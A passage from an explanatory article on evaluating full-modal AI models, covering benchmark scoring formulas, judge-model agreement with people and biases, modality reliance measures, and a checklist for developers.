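- **Choosing modalities.** Another 100 prompts leave the form of the reply open. For each, 25 annotators voted on which modalities a reply should use, and the model earns the share of votes for the combination it produced. If 10 annotators wanted text with a picture, that combination earns 0.4.
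- **Consistency.** A trained judge gives each pair of modalities in the reply a score from 0 to 1.

With T, V and A for the instruction scores of text, visuals and audio, and S for the consistency of a pair, the total is

score = (selection / 2) × [(T + V) × S_TV + (T + A) × S_TA + (V + A) × S_VA]

For GPT-4o, this gives

0.266 / 2 × [(9.51 + 9.70) × 0.51 + (9.51 + 6.64) × 0.56 + (9.70 + 6.64) × 0.67] = 3.96

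The selection score multiplies everything else, so it has a large effect on the total, but it is hard to interpret. When annotators disagree, even the most popular combination scores well below 1, and a reply with all three modalities gets only a third of its vote share. Even so, Ji and colleagues found that the models clearly tended to reply with text alone or with every modality available, whereas people's preferences varied with the request.

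### What the generation score hides

All seven models in the main results wrote instructions for two outside generators, FLUX.1-schnell for images and AudioLDM2-Large for audio, instead of making their own pictures and sounds. As a result, the visual scores all fell between 9.30 and 9.70. Llama 3.1 8B, which can't process images or audio, scored slightly higher on generation than Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.08 against 3.05).

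The researchers repeated the test with other generators. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Generators | Selection | Visual | Audio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell (images), AudioLDM2-Large | 0.266 | 9.70 | 6.64 | 3.96 |
| CogVideoX-2B (video), AudioLDM2-Large | 0.163 | 7.91 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (images), AudioLDM-Small | 0.266 | 6.77 | 5.02 | 3.98 |

Replacing images with video cut the total by 41%, almost entirely because the selection score fell. The part of the formula in square brackets fell by only 4%. In the last row, weaker generators followed instructions much less well, yet the total rose slightly because the judge's consistency scores rose from 0.51 to 0.70 for text and images, and from 0.56 to 0.73 for text and audio. It is hard to see why worse pictures and sounds would fit the text better, so this result is a reason to distrust the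 judge.

That judge, trained on about 5,000 human preferences, agreed with people only 66.4% of the time. Suppose people find one model's replies more consistent than another's in 60% of comparisons. If the judge's errors are equally likely in both directions, it will favour the better model in only 53% of comparisons, which a small test could easily fail to distinguish from chance.

### Newer full-modal benchmarks

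*FysicsWorld* (2025) is much larger, with 3,268 samples in 16 tasks, and covers text, images, audio and video as both inputs and outputs. Its tasks specify the output modality, so they test whether the model can produce a sound or a video, but not whether it would do so without being told to when one would help. *C³PO* (2026) focuses on combining modalities and on counterfactual cases.

*Modality Maturity Index* (Patel, Hupkes and Strader, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, mainly tests how models choose the form of their output. It contains 893 requests that call for up to three of five modalities, with documents as the fifth. Some requests name the form of the reply, but others only imply it, as when a user sends a picture and asks the model to "talk me through" an omelette recipe.

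Their presence score checks only whether the reply contains the right modalities. It is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of returned modalities that the request called for) with recall (the share of required modalities that the model returned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a user asks for a list of ingredients and a tutorial video, a reply with only the list has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. The table gives average scores out of 100 and the share of requests that failed at the input stage, mostly because the model did not accept a modality. These failed requests count as zero.

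| Model | Presence score | Failed inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4 | 8.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.3 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6 | 37.0 |

Precision was above 99% for every model, partly because the score does not penalise unrequested text. The low scores come from missing modalities. No model returned audio, and only GPT-5.4 generated images, while the rest generated only text. The models earned some further credit by linking to existing pictures and videos.

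These scores mostly reflect what each company's API supports. When a model that cannot produce audio replies in text, that isn't evidence of a poor choice of format. Patel and colleagues tested the models without tools and note that products with built-in generators would probably do better. The results predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, but GPT-6 Astra would face the same limit because it also produces only text through its API.

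In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing choice, the researchers gave three models tools for making images, audio and video. With these tools, the models returned 71% of the expected modalities. The researchers also graded the content of the replies against written criteria, weighting each expected modality equally and giving a zero for any that was missing. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.51 out of 1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.36 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.29. The researchers warn against treating these scores as a ranking, because they ran the experiment to test the criteria, all the generators came from Google, and there was no tool for documents.

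Each criterion covers one modality, and the judge sees only that part of the reply. It can check whether a recording pronounces "crochet" correctly, but not whether a narration matches its video. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure consistency between modalities, which is the part eval-anything measured least reliably.

### How often judge models agree with people

In the tool experiment, Gemini 3 Flash judged outputs using the criteria, and people judged the same outputs without the criteria. The model and the people agreed on 70.8% of 1,499 judgements, ranging from 66.5% for images to 74.4% for video. When Patel and colleagues examined outputs that Gemini had passed and people had rejected, most were edits that did not stay faithful to the user's original picture or video. The criteria may be partly responsible, because a grader had to be able to apply them without seeing the original.

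*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 4,000 pairs of responses, 1,000 for each of four tasks. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the response that people preferred. In the last task, models reason about images and may draw pictures as they do so.

| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Text with images | Reasoning | Average |
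|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

GPT-4o, which supplied the win rates for Safe RLHF-V and for much of the work on language feedback, did little better than chance. ImageReward and HPS v2, the two image scorers used as a partial check on language feedback, reached only 54.0% and 54.7%. These pairs are deliberately hard and come from strong generators, so all three judges may be more reliable on outputs from the older models in those experiments.

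People agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but comparing AI judges with them exaggerates the judges' weakness. Before people annotated the generated images and mixed replies, the researchers removed pairs on which nine AI judges nearly all agreed. Afterwards they removed pairs on which people disagreed or had no clear preference, and kept about half. The remaining pairs are therefore unusually hard for AI judges but easy for people to agree on.

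Judges with higher accuracy on the benchmark also picked better responses when choosing the best of eight, with correlations above 0.8 for every model and task.

Judges were less accurate when both responses came from the same model. On generated images, for example, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 70.4% for pairs from the same model and 79.7% for pairs from different models. Reinforcement learning depends on comparing outputs of one policy, so a judge's overall accuracy probably overstates how well it would work as a reward.

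Judges also favoured responses with pictures. On reasoning tasks where only one response contained an image, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time when they preferred that response and 38.9% when they preferred the text. If people preferred each kind of response equally often, GPT-5 would choose the one with the picture about 75% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro about 59%. A model could therefore appear to improve just by adding pictures. Repeated votes by the same judge do not remove such a bias. Hu and colleagues found that taking the majority of nine votes raised accuracy by only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models they tested, and not at all for Qwen3-VL.

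These tests cover only text and images. VA-Judger is a specialised judge for video with sound. *Omni-Judge* (2026) examines whether general full-modal models can do the same job, and *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues) tests judges across text, audio and visual inputs.

### Which inputs the model relies on

A developer cannot tell from an overall score whether a model used every input. Removing or swapping an input can show this, as it does for reward models. The developer can also give the model three inputs that each point to a different answer. *Beyond Text-Dominance* defines a model's preference for a modality as the probability that its answer follows that modality in such a conflict.

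In October 2026, An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, used a version that corrects for answers that seem likely from their wording alone:

reliance on m = P(answer from m, given all inputs and options) / P(answer from m, given only the options)

They converted the three values into shares, p, and measured evenness as

evenness = −(sum of p × log p) / log 3

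This equals 1 when the shares are equal and 0 when the model follows only one modality. The table gives the shares (%) for four small open models.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 23.4 | 56.1 | 20.5 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 8.6 | 59.1 | 32.3 | 0.807 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.8 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 0.939 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 21.3 | 61.3 | 17.4 | 0.849 |
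| Average shares | 19.5 | 56.9 | 23.5 | 0.892 |

All four relied mainly on the image. A model that split its answers equally between two modalities and ignored the third would still score 0.63 for evenness, so a score of 0.892 is less good than it sounds. Perfect evenness isn't the right goal either, since many questions concern only one of the inputs.

The researchers argue that models often perceive a sound correctly but fail to use it when they answer. To address this, they have the model first describe an input in words, then answer using both the description and the original inputs. When the models described the audio and answered in a single response, the average audio share rose from 23.5% to 41.9%. The method also raised the four models' average accuracy on OmniBench, which combines pictures and sound, from 34.7% to 43.6%.

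This is reasonable evidence that the models had unused information, because they wrote the descriptions themselves. But the test for that information is lenient, since a description passes if it mentions one of the key elements in the reference. Gemma 4 E2B also started at 21.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of its gain may come from answering in a usable format. The larger Qwen3-Omni-30B improved by only one point.

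Which modality a model favours depends on the test. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) reports that audio models strongly favour text when a recording and a written passage contradict each other. It tests each version of a fact in both modalities and both orders, so an unbiased model would follow each modality half the time. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) compares these conflicts with conflicts between two texts as a control. If a model handles both equally badly, its problem is with contradictions in general rather than with audio.

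In everyday use, the best response to a contradiction may be to point it out. If a shop's website lists it as open but its recorded message says it is closed, a user needs to know both. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) tests ten models on similar conflicts and examines whether they abstain when they should. One model, GPT-4o-mini, received another model's written description of the audio, so its results reflect both models.

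### A checklist for developers

1. **Hold out human judgements.** Set aside realistic requests, and have people compare replies from before and after training without knowing which is which. Where possible, ask the people who made the requests. With 400 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a gain of two or three points could be chance.
2. **Use judges that played no part in training.** Choose one from a different model family than any that supplied labels or rewards, and measure its agreement with the held-out human judgements, using pairs of replies from the trained model. Check separately whether it favours longer replies or replies with pictures.
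3. **Report results by modality and by criterion.** Give separate figures for the choice of output, the quality of each part and the consistency between parts. Count rejected inputs separately from wrong answers, and name any outside generators. Repeating the test with a different generator shows how much of the score depends on it.
4. **Include cases where modalities disagree.** In some, the question should make clear which input to follow. In others, the right response should be to report the conflict or ask the user. Vary which modality is correct, so that a model cannot do well by always trusting the picture or the text.
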